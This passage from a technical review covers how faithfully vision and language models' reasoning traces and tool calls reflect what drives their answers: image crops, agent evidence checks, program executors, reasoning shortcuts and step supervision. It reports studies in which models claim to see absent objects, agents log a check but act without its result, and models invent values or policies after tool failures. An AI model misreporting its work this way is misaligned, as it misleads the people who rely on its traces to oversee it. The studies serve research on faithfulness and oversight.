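Wrong crops greatly reduced Mini-o3's accuracy, while Shao and colleagues' models did about as well without crops as with them. One reason is that a crop of the wrong place can cause a model to keep searching or answer incorrectly, whereas a note that the image was skipped gives it no false information. When Wang and colleagues returned obviously faulty black images, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 29.3 points, compared with 60.7 with random crops. In the glove example, it produced an apology for the technical problem and answered from the original photograph. Mini-o3, however, did no better with black images than with random crops.

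*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that mainly use search. Reliable results helped them, but persistently misleading ones could leave them worse off than agents that received no evidence. We therefore can't measure how much a tool helps by how much accuracy falls when its results are wrong. Mini-o3 lost 64.2 points when given random crops, but having the tool had raised its accuracy by only 5.5 points.

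The timing of the change also matters. Mini-o3 was trained with relevant crops and learned to keep searching until it found one, but the audit made the crops irrelevant at test time. TextCall models were trained without returned images. The two sets of results are consistent if training determines whether a model depends on its crops. This is plausible because Mini-o3, DeepEyes and the TextCall models all started from the same base model.

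### What models write about their crops

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, October 2025) replaced image crops with the wrong regions and, separately, used GPT-4o to insert mistakes into the written reasoning. On V\*, the wrong crops lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 1.05 points and the wrong text lowered it by 13.09. For Pixel Reasoner, the losses were 1.64 and 8.20 points.

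The comparison somewhat favours the text, because an inserted mistake can assert something false about the answer, whereas a crop of the wrong region usually lacks the evidence. The researchers also kept the original text when they replaced the crops, so in a run with several crops, that text could already describe what an earlier crop had shown. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model write new text after each random crop, and they too found almost no effect on DeepEyes.

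Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the crops supported the model's answer. On V\*, half of DeepEyes's crops did, compared with 26% of Pixel Reasoner's. DeepEyes's rate was 76% on questions about one object but 10% on questions about how two objects are placed, which a crop of a single object cannot settle.

In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (November 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues checked what models write just after receiving a crop. They replaced the first crop with one that definitely contained the object in question or one that definitely did not.

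| Model | Claims to see an absent object | Denies seeing a present object |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes claimed to see the object almost regardless of what the crop showed. CodeV made the opposite mistake of denying that an object was there when the crop showed it, although its developers had trained it to zoom in on the right region. It still answered 84.8% of V\* questions correctly. In one example, it cropped the right area, denied that Mickey Mouse was there, zoomed in several more times and then gave the correct answer.

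These errors are false descriptions of a crop, whereas VEG concerns whether the crop's content affects the answer. False descriptions are easier to detect, because a reader can look at the crop. In ordinary use, though, a reader may see few of them. The error rates that Zhao and colleagues report for DeepEyes's own crops imply that about 72% contained the object, so "I can see it" was usually true, even though the model would have written it whether or not the object was there. A reader therefore can't tell from a correct description whether the crop affected the answer.

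Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see when this began. During training, the model's accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of claiming to see absent objects rose from 51.7% to 100%. Like Wang and colleagues, they suspect the cause is rewarding only the final answer, because a model can earn that reward without using the crop.

FaithTWI shows that a model can learn to use what its tools return. Zhao and colleagues trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions where a correct image crop helps. It describes its crops accurately, and it scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with tools and 71.5% without them.

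### Agents that act without the evidence

Agents can also use tools to change things, for example by issuing a refund. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act. Before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent must check that this charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. Information about another charge of the same amount is not enough, even if the refund turns out to be correct.

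Software compares the log of each run with a hidden list of required facts. Human reviewers checked 300 logs and found that the software had wrongly accepted 3 actions and wrongly rejected 2. A skipped check is easier to detect than an idle crop because it is missing from the log.

The study covers ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. On tasks that called for a single action, 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs with an attempted action, depending on the combination, made the attempt before completing the checks. The figure was 38.8% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and 45.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. When agents completed the checks first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time.

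In October 2026, the researchers reported a further experiment on 43 of these tasks. They made one decisive record unavailable and left the instructions and tools unchanged. GLM-5.2 still acted without it in 46.5% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash each did so in 53.5%. Withholding the record made the agents between 37 and 45 percentage points less likely to act, so they had not ignored the evidence altogether.

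Of the 66 runs in which an agent acted without the record, 65 included a call to the tool that would normally have supplied it. Someone who skimmed the list of calls would conclude that the agent had checked. They would have to look at what the tool returned, and when, to see that the agent hadn't obtained the fact it needed.

Telling the agents that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. When the requester said that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory, the agents acted much less often, in 6 to 10 of the 43 cases, perhaps because the message drew their attention to the gap. Their behaviour depended on how the absence came up as well as on the absence itself.

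### What a log of calls establishes

The software that runs a tool can record each call and its result. This log proves that a call happened, whereas a model's written claim to have "checked carefully" does not prove that it checked anything. If a required check is missing from a complete log, the agent did not use the tools to perform it. But the log does not show how much a result affected the answer, if at all.

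The model's statements about a tool's result need a separate check. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) forced models to call a tool that returned nothing usable. In 14.10% of responses, the model either stated a value that the result did not support or invented a policy or limitation as an excuse. The rate fell to 0.87% when the instructions required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded.

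Using a tool's result also does not make the answer reliable. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave agents faulty tool results and recorded whether the agents treated them as a problem. The agents did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. An agent that accepts a wrong value depends fully on its tool, and its trace may faithfully record how it reached a wrong answer.

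A developer who controls the tool can test whether a result affects the model's answer by replacing the result and running the model again. This works even with closed models, whereas VEG also requires the model's answer probabilities. Wang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which crop images inside the company's own system. The evidence on crops that don't affect the answer therefore comes from open models, most of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *ToolGate* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, where most tool calls left the immediate answer unchanged. Calls corrected a wrong answer about as often as they made a correct one wrong.

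Cropping is also an unusual tool because it returns part of an image the model already has. A database can return a fact the model could not have guessed, so a model that ignores it will usually answer wrongly. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, built 1,000 tasks of this general kind in fields such as finance and medicine, together with control tasks that needed no tool. The best of 19 models handled its tools properly in 86.33% of cases. Accuracy is a better measure of tool use on such tasks than on V\*, but it still can't distinguish a model that ignored the result from one that never called the tool.

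## What is gained when software computes the answer

A model that writes its own answer can ignore whatever its tools return. Some developers therefore let the model write only a program or the argument of a single tool call. An external executor, ordinary software such as a Python interpreter or a logic solver, then computes the answer. This is the strictest structural constraint on a trace, because the model can affect the answer only through the program or argument it writes.

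### Programs as traces

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided the work into two stages. In the Translation stage, a language model turns the question into a chain of symbolic steps. In the Problem Solving stage, a deterministic solver runs the chain. They called the design "faithful-by-construction" and tried it on ten datasets from four domains. Asked how many of three dogs are black if all but one are, a model might write:

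`dogs = 3`
`not_black = 1`
`answer = dogs - not_black`

Python then returns 2, a number the model never wrote.

Visual programming applies the same idea to images. *Visual Programming* (2022) describes VisProg, and *ViperGPT* (2023) describes a system that writes Python. Their programs look much like those of module networks, but the functions they call are existing vision models instead of modules trained together. In ViperGPT, the process has two steps:

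program = π(question)

result = φ(image, program)

Here π is the language model and φ is the executor. The language model doesn't see the image when it writes the program, so the image can affect the result only through the functions the program calls. VisProg's interpreter runs the program line by line and stores each output under a name. It also assembles the inputs and outputs into an illustrated record that users can read to find where a run went wrong.

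The design is still used for logic problems. *SymbolLKG* (2026) has a language model translate a problem into code for a solver such as Z3, which looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints. For example, a statement that three people have different ages becomes three variables and a constraint that their values differ. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) also uses a solver but adds a looser kind of reasoning for cases where the model mistranslates the problem or the problem has no unique answer.

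### What the guarantee covers

When an executor runs the program, the program determines the answer. If someone changes `not_black = 1` to `not_black = 2` and runs the program again, the result must be 1. The model cannot use the question to restore the old answer, which Qwen3-235B apparently did when researchers edited its code traces.

*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system and calls its reasoning faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct. A correct answer requires a correct formulation, but the answer depends on the program even when the formulation is wrong. If the model writes `dogs = 4` by mistake, the solver returns 3, and a reader can see where the 3 came from.

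The guarantee does not cover why the model wrote this program. The program `answer = 2` would satisfy it but explain nothing. If the user adds, "I think only one of them is black," a model that tends to agree with users might write `not_black = 2`, and the trace would show the subtraction but not the suggestion that led to it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* page names the interpretability of the Translation stage as the remaining challenge.

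ViperGPT is better protected here because the model that writes the program hasn't seen the photograph, so it can't copy an answer from the photograph into the program. It can still guess from the wording of the question, as the question-only network did in the original module networks.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the learned functions that a program calls. One of VisProg's modules, `Vqa`, answers questions about images. A program could pass it the whole question in one line, much as a program in the 2020 audit could consist of `extract-answer` alone. The executor would run that line exactly as written, but the reader wouldn't learn how the module counted the dogs.

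Some systems also have learned components outside the program. In *Logic-LM*, a language model may translate the solver's result back into ordinary language and could make a mistake in doing so. *PropTest* (2024) mentions that visual programming systems have a "fallback" model that can answer from the image. When the fallback supplies the answer, the program does not explain that answer.

*SymbolLKG* returns error messages to the language model until the code runs or time runs out. This catches code that crashes, but a program that requires "at least two black dogs" instead of "exactly two" runs without error. Because the solver can rigorously prove an answer to the wrong problem, the paper goes too far in claiming that the output deserves more trust than chain-of-thought prompting can attain.

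### How researchers evaluate these systems

Most recent evaluations examine answers and the causes of errors. *PropTest* generates small tests that a program's result should pass, such as checking that the answer to a question about a quantity is not a location. These tests improved accuracy on several sets of visual questions, but a wrong number would still pass this check because it has the right type.

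*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports a manual analysis of VisProg on 100 random examples from each of three datasets, including the NLVR2 photographs used in the 2020 audit. Most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. In one example, the question was whether an image contained a plastic laptop or chair. The program correctly located both objects and checked whether each was plastic, but the vision model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 for the laptop when the correct answer was "yes", which made the final answer wrong.

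Errors can come from the program as well as from the vision models it calls. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) traces ViperGPT's poor results on adding handwritten digits to its object detector, which runs first. ViperGPT did well on two logic tasks where the detector found all the digits or shapes. But when CodeLlama-13B wrote the programs instead of GPT-4o, an incorrect program reduced accuracy on the addition task to almost 0%.

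Sorting wrong answers by cause would miss right answers that came from wrong module outputs, which were the main problem in the 2020 audit. Finding those cases requires checking the steps behind correct answers too. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) comes closer to this by treating the lines of a program and its intermediate variables as reasoning steps to evaluate. Code makes it easy to see which value each step received and returned, but not whether that value is true of the photograph.

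### Handing the final rule to a tool

Somov and colleagues found that models often failed to follow edits to their own checklists, queries and code traces. They then repeated the tests with a tool that applied the final rule. Instead of giving the grade or verdict itself, the model wrote a call such as `tool([True, True, False])`, and the tool's result counted as the model's answer.

The researchers report the gap between how often a model's answer matched its own form and how often it also matched the edited one. With the tool, the gap was below 0.03 for most combinations of eight models and four tasks. The main exceptions were on the chemistry grades, where two small models, Gemma-2 2B and Falcon-3 3B, had gaps of 0.26 and 0.18. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had gaps of at most 0.02 on that task.

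These results are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. The tool applies the rule perfectly, so the test now checks only whether the model copies the edited form into the call. Suppose the form lists which of three dogs are black, and an experimenter changes `[True, True, False]` to `[True, False, False]`. The model passes if it writes the second list in the call. Even a model that would have answered "two" from the photograph passes if it copies the list, because the tool computes the answer. The whole system now follows edits, which is useful to a teacher who corrects a checklist and wants the grade to change. But the experiment doesn't show that the model itself relies on the form any more than before.

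The exceptions fit this reading. Somov and colleagues suggest that the small models had trouble writing the checklist as a correctly formatted argument, which is a failure of copying. Because the gap is a difference between two scores, it is also near zero for a model that fails both before and after the edit, so a small gap does not always mean success.

Somov and colleagues conclude that the original gap arose largely because the models had trouble applying the rule themselves. For the code traces, they instead attribute the gap to models bypassing the trace, because the more capable models had followed edits less often. However, the tool closed most of the gap for code traces too.

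The computational explanation is plausible for chemistry grades, where the model has to add up weighted items. It is less convincing for fact-checking, where the rule only combines a few yes-or-no answers. The researchers suggest that in fact-checking, models tend not to revise a verdict once they have chosen it, and the results with the tool can't distinguish between the two explanations. The size of the improvement on fact-checking is also uncertain, because the paper's text and main table give different gaps without the tool. For Qwen3-8B the gap is 0.63 in the text and 0.41 in the table, and for Qwen3-1.7B it is 0.62 and 0.17.

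In ordinary use, nobody edits the checklist, and the model fills it in before calling the tool. If the model already favors a 6 for an essay, it can mark six items as true, and the tool will return 6. The grade then depends entirely on the checklist, even though the model filled it in to justify a 6.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

Exact logic can also coexist with wrong steps for a reason unrelated to language models. For example, a self-driving car's neural network can mistake pedestrians for red lights while the car still stops whenever it should. This is a reasoning shortcut, which Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* as a reading of the concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Better training on the same labels can't remove the shortcut, because it already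 fits them as well as possible.

The rule XOR, written ⊕, gives the clearest example. It takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True bits | Correct label | Bits as read | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every label is right even though every bit is wrong, because the two flips cancel out and (1 − a) ⊕ (1 − b) = a ⊕ b. The table covers all possible inputs, so more training examples would not expose the error. Similarly, a network that swaps black and brown could correctly answer every question about whether two dogs, each black or brown, have the same colour, even though its trace would describe both dogs wrongly each time.

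The 2023 experiments used three bits, with a label of 1 when an odd number of them were 1. Flipping all three bits changes the label, so the simple swap no longer works. But if the network reads the three bits together, it can mistake any combination for another with the same label. Each label has four combinations, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 ways of reading the bits that get every label right, and only one of them reads every bit correctly.

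If the network reads each bit separately with the same function α, only the correct α fits the labels. For the input 0, 0, 0, the rule gives α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(0), which equals α(0), so α(0) must be 0. The input 0, 0, 1 then forces α(1) to be 1. All three bits must share the same function because, with a separate function for each position, the network could flip two of the bits without changing the label.

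Marconato and colleagues tested three designs (DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks), using 30 runs of each that had learned the labels almost perfectly. Every run had learned a shortcut when the network processed the bits together, but none had when it processed them separately. For sums of two handwritten digits, processing the digits separately reduced the share of runs with shortcuts from 83–100% to zero.

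This remedy works for sums but not for two-bit XOR. The later overview by Marconato and colleagues explains why, using a condition that other researchers proved. A shared reader can learn the right concepts if inputs made of one repeated concept get a different label for each concept. Sums meet this condition because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, but XOR does not because 0 ⊕ 0 and 1 ⊕ 1 are both 0. Even when the condition holds, small label errors allow larger concept errors. With two digits, the bound on the concept error rate grows with the square root of the label error rate, so a 1% error rate in the sums allows about 10% in the digits, up to a constant factor.

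### Conditions and remedies

The 2023 paper gives a formula for the number of ways to read the concepts that get every training label right:

count = number of mappings α for which rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data

Here g is a true combination of concepts, and α(g) is what the network reads. The formula assumes that the input fully determines the true concepts and that these determine the label. If the count is 1, only the correct reading remains. The count depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the network's design, so changing any of these is a possible remedy.

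Training on a second task can rule out a shortcut that the first task allows. In one experiment, the network saw only the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3, with their sums. It could read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 and still get all three sums right. Training on the products as well rules this out, because reading 1 and 3 as 0 and 4 gives a product of 0 instead of 3. On a scale from 0 to 100, the F1 for recognising the digits was 0.0 with sums alone, between 38 and 78 with products alone, and above 98 with both. Marconato and colleagues prove that training on several tasks amounts to training on one task that combines all their rules. It is difficult to find tasks that rule out the remaining shortcuts.

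Another remedy is to require the network to reconstruct the input from the concepts it has read. It then can't give two different inputs the same concepts, which reduces the 65,536 readings of three bits to 4! × 4! = 576. This doesn't rule out the swap of 0 and 1 in the two-bit task, because the network still gives them different concepts.

Annotating some of the concepts is more direct. In a harder addition task, each training pair contained either two even digits or two odd ones. The even pairs were 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network could read 0 as 1, 2 as 3, both 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7, and still get every even sum right. Annotating the 4s should be enough to prevent this, because if the network reads 4 correctly, the sums determine 6 and 8, which then determine 0 and 2. Annotating the 9s does the same for the odd digits.

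Training did not reliably find this solution. The table shows the average F1 for recognising the digits, from 0 to 100. All the networks read each digit separately. "Spread" means an added incentive to use all ten digits about equally often.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Spread | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
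| Annotated 4s and 9s | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Annotations and spread | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Semantic Loss always scored above 99 on the sums but never above 62 on the digits, even with combinations of remedies not shown here. It uses a small neural network to produce the label, and the researchers suspect this extra flexibility is why the remedies helped it less. The flexible counting module in the 2020 audit had a similar effect.

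The problem also occurred in real driving scenes, where DeepProbLog had to recognise 21 concepts, such as a red light or a clear road, and choose among four actions. Its logic guaranteed that it never chose to stop and move forward at once. But the logic could only keep the actions consistent with the concepts the network predicted, whether or not those were correct. Without concept annotations, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. Annotations raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2.

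When developers can't remove a shortcut, the system could at least report its uncertainty about the affected concepts. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) shows why many systems can't do this. For the bits 1, 0 in the XOR task, a network with the right uncertainty would give half the probability to 1, 0 and half to 0, 1. Most systems predict each bit independently. If each bit has a 0.5 chance of being 1, all four combinations get a quarter of the probability, including 0, 0 and 1, 1, which give the wrong label. Training on labels therefore favours confident predictions of the bits, even wrong ones. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes an alternative that trains five to ten networks and encourages them to find different shortcuts. The labels don't determine the concepts on which the networks disagree, so annotators can start with those.

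### Which uncertainties remain

ViperGPT and VisProg avoid one cause of reasoning shortcuts because their vision models are trained before being used in a program. The overview suggests that training on huge numbers of captioned images may have the same effect as combining annotated concepts with multiple tasks. But these models still get some basic visual concepts wrong, and tuning them on final answers alone would bring back the incentive for shortcuts.

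Language models that write both the concepts and the program can have a related problem, which the overview calls "symbol hallucinations". The model invents concepts that are poorly connected to the input, but the program still gives accurate answers. The cause is different because there is no fixed rule to exploit, and researchers have not yet worked out how far the theory of reasoning shortcuts applies.

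An executor makes the answer depend on the visible steps and makes the effect of any edit predictable, but it doesn't show that the model translated the question correctly or that `find[dogs]` found the dogs. Running the program again doesn't show this either, so someone still has to compare the program with the question and the module outputs with the photograph. In the 2020 audit, the simplest counting module already worked like a small executor, and the other modules' outputs still scored far below what was attainable.

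## Training the intermediate steps directly

Restricting the counting module made the network's answer depend on the outputs of `find` and `filter`, but those outputs were still mostly wrong. The audit's other remedy was step supervision, which gives some modules their own training targets. Language model developers have since tried related methods that reward a step for being correct, seeming correct to another model, or affecting the answer.

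### A second loss for the steps

Outcome-only training minimises the answer loss, which is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Step supervision adds a loss for every step that has a known target:

total loss = answer loss + λ × sum of step losses

The number λ sets how much the steps count relative to the answer. In an image network, the target y for a box is 1 if the module should select the box and 0 if it should not. If the module gives the box a probability p, then:

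step loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose `find[dogs]` does the filtering that `filter[black]` should do, and gives the brown dog a probability of 0.01. The count is right, so the answer loss doesn't correct this. But the brown dog is a dog, so y is 1 and its box adds −log 0.01, or 4.6, to the total. At a probability of 0.99 it would add only 0.01, so training raises p. The count is then too high, and the answer loss trains `filter` to remove the brown dog. Labels for `find` can therefore improve `filter` too.

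### Results in module networks

For the image network, Subramanian and colleagues took labels from another dataset, GQA, whose photographs come with hand-drawn boxes. They used simple questions such as "Are there any red cars?", which need only `find` and `filter`. A proposed box counted as positive if it overlapped a labelled box by more than 75%, and as negative if by less than 25%. They first trained the network on these labels and GQA's answers, then on the NLVR2 sentences with answers alone.

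The table gives F1 for each module. All three networks use graph-count, the small counting module that has no access to the image. `with-relation` selects objects that have some relation to others.

| Training | `find` | `filter` | `with-relation` | `relocate` | All modules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 69.6% |
| Box labels first | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 69.6% |
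| Box labels first, other words blanked out | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 68.7% |

The labels improved the steps without lowering accuracy, and the improvement lasted through the later training on answers alone. `with-relation` also improved, although it had no labels, while `relocate` barely changed. The best network's F1 of 0.47 is about half of the attainable maximum of 0.89. Under the audit's other scoring methods, it reached between 49% and 70% of the maximum.

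The researchers did not combine box labels with the original counting module, which could see the image and might not have used the corrected outputs. The labels make a module's output correct, and the restricted counter makes the answer depend on that output.

For text, simple rules picked out the numbers and dates that two modules, `find-num` and `find-date`, should return. Training on these targets improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) and raised the answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. `find` had no targets, but its score also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6. The outputs were still far from correct. For a module that should mark two phrases equally, a score of 6.5 means a probability of about 4% on each.

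Step supervision also helped the text network with operations it had not seen in training. The training questions involved maximums and "greater than", and the test questions involved minimums and "less than". The network had correct programs throughout. Its answer score on the test questions was 32.3 without step supervision and 78.3 with it.

A likely reason is that the two kinds of question share their earlier steps. If `find-num` returns the length of every touchdown, the next module can pick the shortest as easily as the longest. But if `find-num` has learned to return only the longest, which is enough for every training question, the next module can't find the shortest.

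The image networks showed no such benefit, and the least faithful one tended to do best on new programs. But these networks also had different counting modules and received different parts of the sentence, so comparing them is less informative about step supervision than the text experiment, where only the step targets changed.

### Scoring each line of written reasoning

Applied to written reasoning, step supervision is called process supervision. A person or a trained model scores each step, and the scores count in training alongside the answer:

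reward = answer score + λ × average step score

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) credits *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) with showing that feedback on each step can work much better than feedback on answers alone.

Process supervision trains a model to write correct intermediate steps, but it doesn't train the model to base its answer on them. Suppose two models write the same correct description of the three dogs and conclude that two are black. One works out its answer from this description. The other gets its answer directly from the photograph and would say "two" whatever it had written. Both receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first.

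The module networks avoided this problem because graph-count had no access to the photograph, but a language model has no such restriction. Process supervision can still indirectly make answers depend more on the written steps when questions are too hard to answer without them, because a model that learns to write better steps gains more from using them. But it also fully rewards accurate reasoning that omits a cause of the answer, such as a comparison of flights that leaves out the remark about an airline's labour practices.

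The source of the scores also matters. The GQA annotators drew their boxes without seeing the network's output, so the network could not improve its score by making that output more convincing. Software can similarly check a line of arithmetic without being influenced by how convincing it looks. For most sentences, though, a person or model assigns the score by judging whether the text seems right. That judgement may be accurate, but it can also reward text for being plausible, and a model trained on it may learn to write whatever the judge finds convincing.

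### Preference training on edited steps

A more direct way to make a model's answer depend on its intermediate steps is to edit a step and reward the model for following the edit. Somov and colleagues did this with the same kinds of checklists, queries and code traces they had used to test models. If an edit reduced the number of true items on a chemistry checklist from seven to six, they trained the model to prefer the answer "6" over "7".

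They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training:

margin = log [P(6) / P(7)] in the trained model − log [P(6) / P(7)] in the frozen copy

loss = −log σ(0.1 × margin)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin starts at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. The loss falls as the model's preference for "6" grows.

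The table shows accuracy and strong faithfulness before and after training. Strong faithfulness is the share of items on which the answer matches the model's own form and also follows the edited one.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: strong faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: strong faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grades | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 0.17 → 0.34 | 0.27 → 0.29 |
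| Claims | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.26 → 0.29 |
| Tables | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.46 → 0.76 | 0.17 → 0.18 |
| Program output | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.24 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.34 |

Qwen3-8B's improvement on chemistry grades is by far the largest, but it seems to come mainly from adding up checklists more accurately, whether or not they had been edited. Before training, 63% of its grades matched its own checklist, and afterwards 86% did. Among those matching grades, the share that also followed an edit to the checklist barely changed, from 83% to 85%.

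On claims, the same calculation gives a fall from 43% to 31%. Qwen3-8B became much more accurate, and its verdicts nearly always matched its own checklist, but it was less likely to change a verdict when the checklist changed. This may be because training taught it to judge claims. When the researchers correct a wrong checklist, the verdict that follows from the corrected version is also the true one. If the training pairs included such corrections, the model could learn to give the right verdict without relying more on the checklist.

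There are signs of greater dependence elsewhere. Among Qwen3-8B's self-consistent answers, the share that followed the edit rose from 68% to 79% on tables and from 55% to 62% on program output. Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 0.12 on program output is less certain, because its scores had a standard deviation of 0.14 over three training runs. They varied partly because the model did not always use the required format.

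These results are modest given how close the training signal is to the test. Training and testing both use edited forms on the same four tasks, so the results don't show whether a model trained on checklists would follow edits to free text.

Telling the model to treat the form as the ultimate truth was less reliable than training. The instruction raised average strong faithfulness across 12 models from 0.46 to 0.48 on chemistry grades and from 0.46 to 0.51 on claims, but its effect varied widely by model and task. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on chemistry but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on claims, while Llama-3.1-8B fell on chemistry and rose on claims.

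### Rewards for useful crops

In models that crop photographs, the tool's output gives developers something to score besides the text. Hou and colleagues trained a model called CodeV, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a reward that combines the answer and the crops:

reward = a × answer score + b × average crop score

They kept b smaller than a so that the answer mattered more. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored each crop on whether it contained any useful evidence for the question. It was given the question and the crop but not CodeV's reasoning or code, because judging those directly had proved unreliable and resource-intensive in early experiments. CodeV therefore could not raise its crop score by describing a bad crop well. It lost reward for obvious misuse of the tool, and very large crops in which the object was hard to see usually scored poorly.

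GPT-4o tested the result by judging whether at least one crop contained the object in question. On V\*, at least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's. CodeV produced useful crops at roughly 1.3 to 2 times the rate of the other models that regularly used tools. It was also about 10 points more accurate on V\* than the model it was built from.

The test judge was a different model from the training judge, but it answered nearly the same question. The improvement therefore shows that CodeV learned to crop the right place, but not that it used what was in the crop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues later found that CodeV usually denied seeing objects that its crops showed, which gives reason to doubt that it used them.

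Liu and colleagues used a stricter reward and also tested dependence. They first required that a separate model be able to answer the question correctly from the crops alone. That requirement by itself led the model to crop very large areas, sometimes the entire photograph. They therefore multiplied the reward by a term for small crops:

crop reward = α × s × (average crop size ÷ this attempt's crop size)

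Here s is 1 if the crops are enough to answer correctly and 0 otherwise, α sets the weight of the crop reward, and the average is over several attempts at the same question. The table compares the resulting model on V\* with Pixel Reasoner, whose training method it builds on.

| Measure | Pixel Reasoner | With the crop reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crops support the model's answer | 26% | 61% |
| Crops are enough to answer correctly | 41% | 76% |
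| Accuracy lost when crops are wrong | 1.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Accuracy lost when the text contains mistakes | 8.2 points | 17.8 points |

The second measure, which rose by 35 points, is almost the same as the training reward, although GPT-4o judged it in the test and Qwen2.5-VL-72B in training. The third measure uses an intervention that played no part in training, and it rose by only about 2 points. On the two versions of HR-Bench, wrong crops still lowered the trained model's accuracy by less than 2 points. Most of the model's crops now contained what it needed to answer, but replacing them rarely changed whether it answered correctly.

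The 3.7-point loss may understate how much the model used its crops, because the original text stayed in place and could preserve what the model had learned from the right crops. The larger loss from mistakes in the text is consistent with this, but also with the model relying more on its text for other reasons.

*DeFacto* (2025) describes a way to build an intervention into training. The model selects boxes in the image, writes reasoning based on them and answers. Some training images have the regions containing the evidence masked, and for these the model should answer "unknown". If a model says a glove is rubber because gloves used with food usually are, it does well on the ordinary photograph but loses reward when the glove is masked.

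This signal rewards the model for relying on evidence in the photograph, but the model may still not rely on the trace. It could use the whole image to detect whether the glove is visible and choose its boxes afterwards. It could also learn to answer "unknown" whenever part of the image is masked. Masking an irrelevant region would expose this, because the model should still give its usual answer.

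### Rewards for steps that agree with each other

Models that drive cars have a longer chain of steps to supervise. The planner in Foutter and colleagues' July 2026 study describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and outputs a path. The researchers trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge whether five pairs agree: the image and the description, the description and the justification, the justification and the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. Leaving out a small term for correct formatting, the planner's reward was:

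reward = −path error + sum of log P(pair is consistent)

The logarithm makes the penalty for a single clear contradiction large. A pair with a probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.1, while a pair with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. A better description of the road therefore can't easily offset the penalty for a path that contradicts its justification.

The table shows results on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

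| What further training rewarded | Path error | Traces with all steps consistent |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Agreement with reference reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Path that depends on the reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Accurate path and consistent steps (Pinocchio) | 4.32 | 61.4% |

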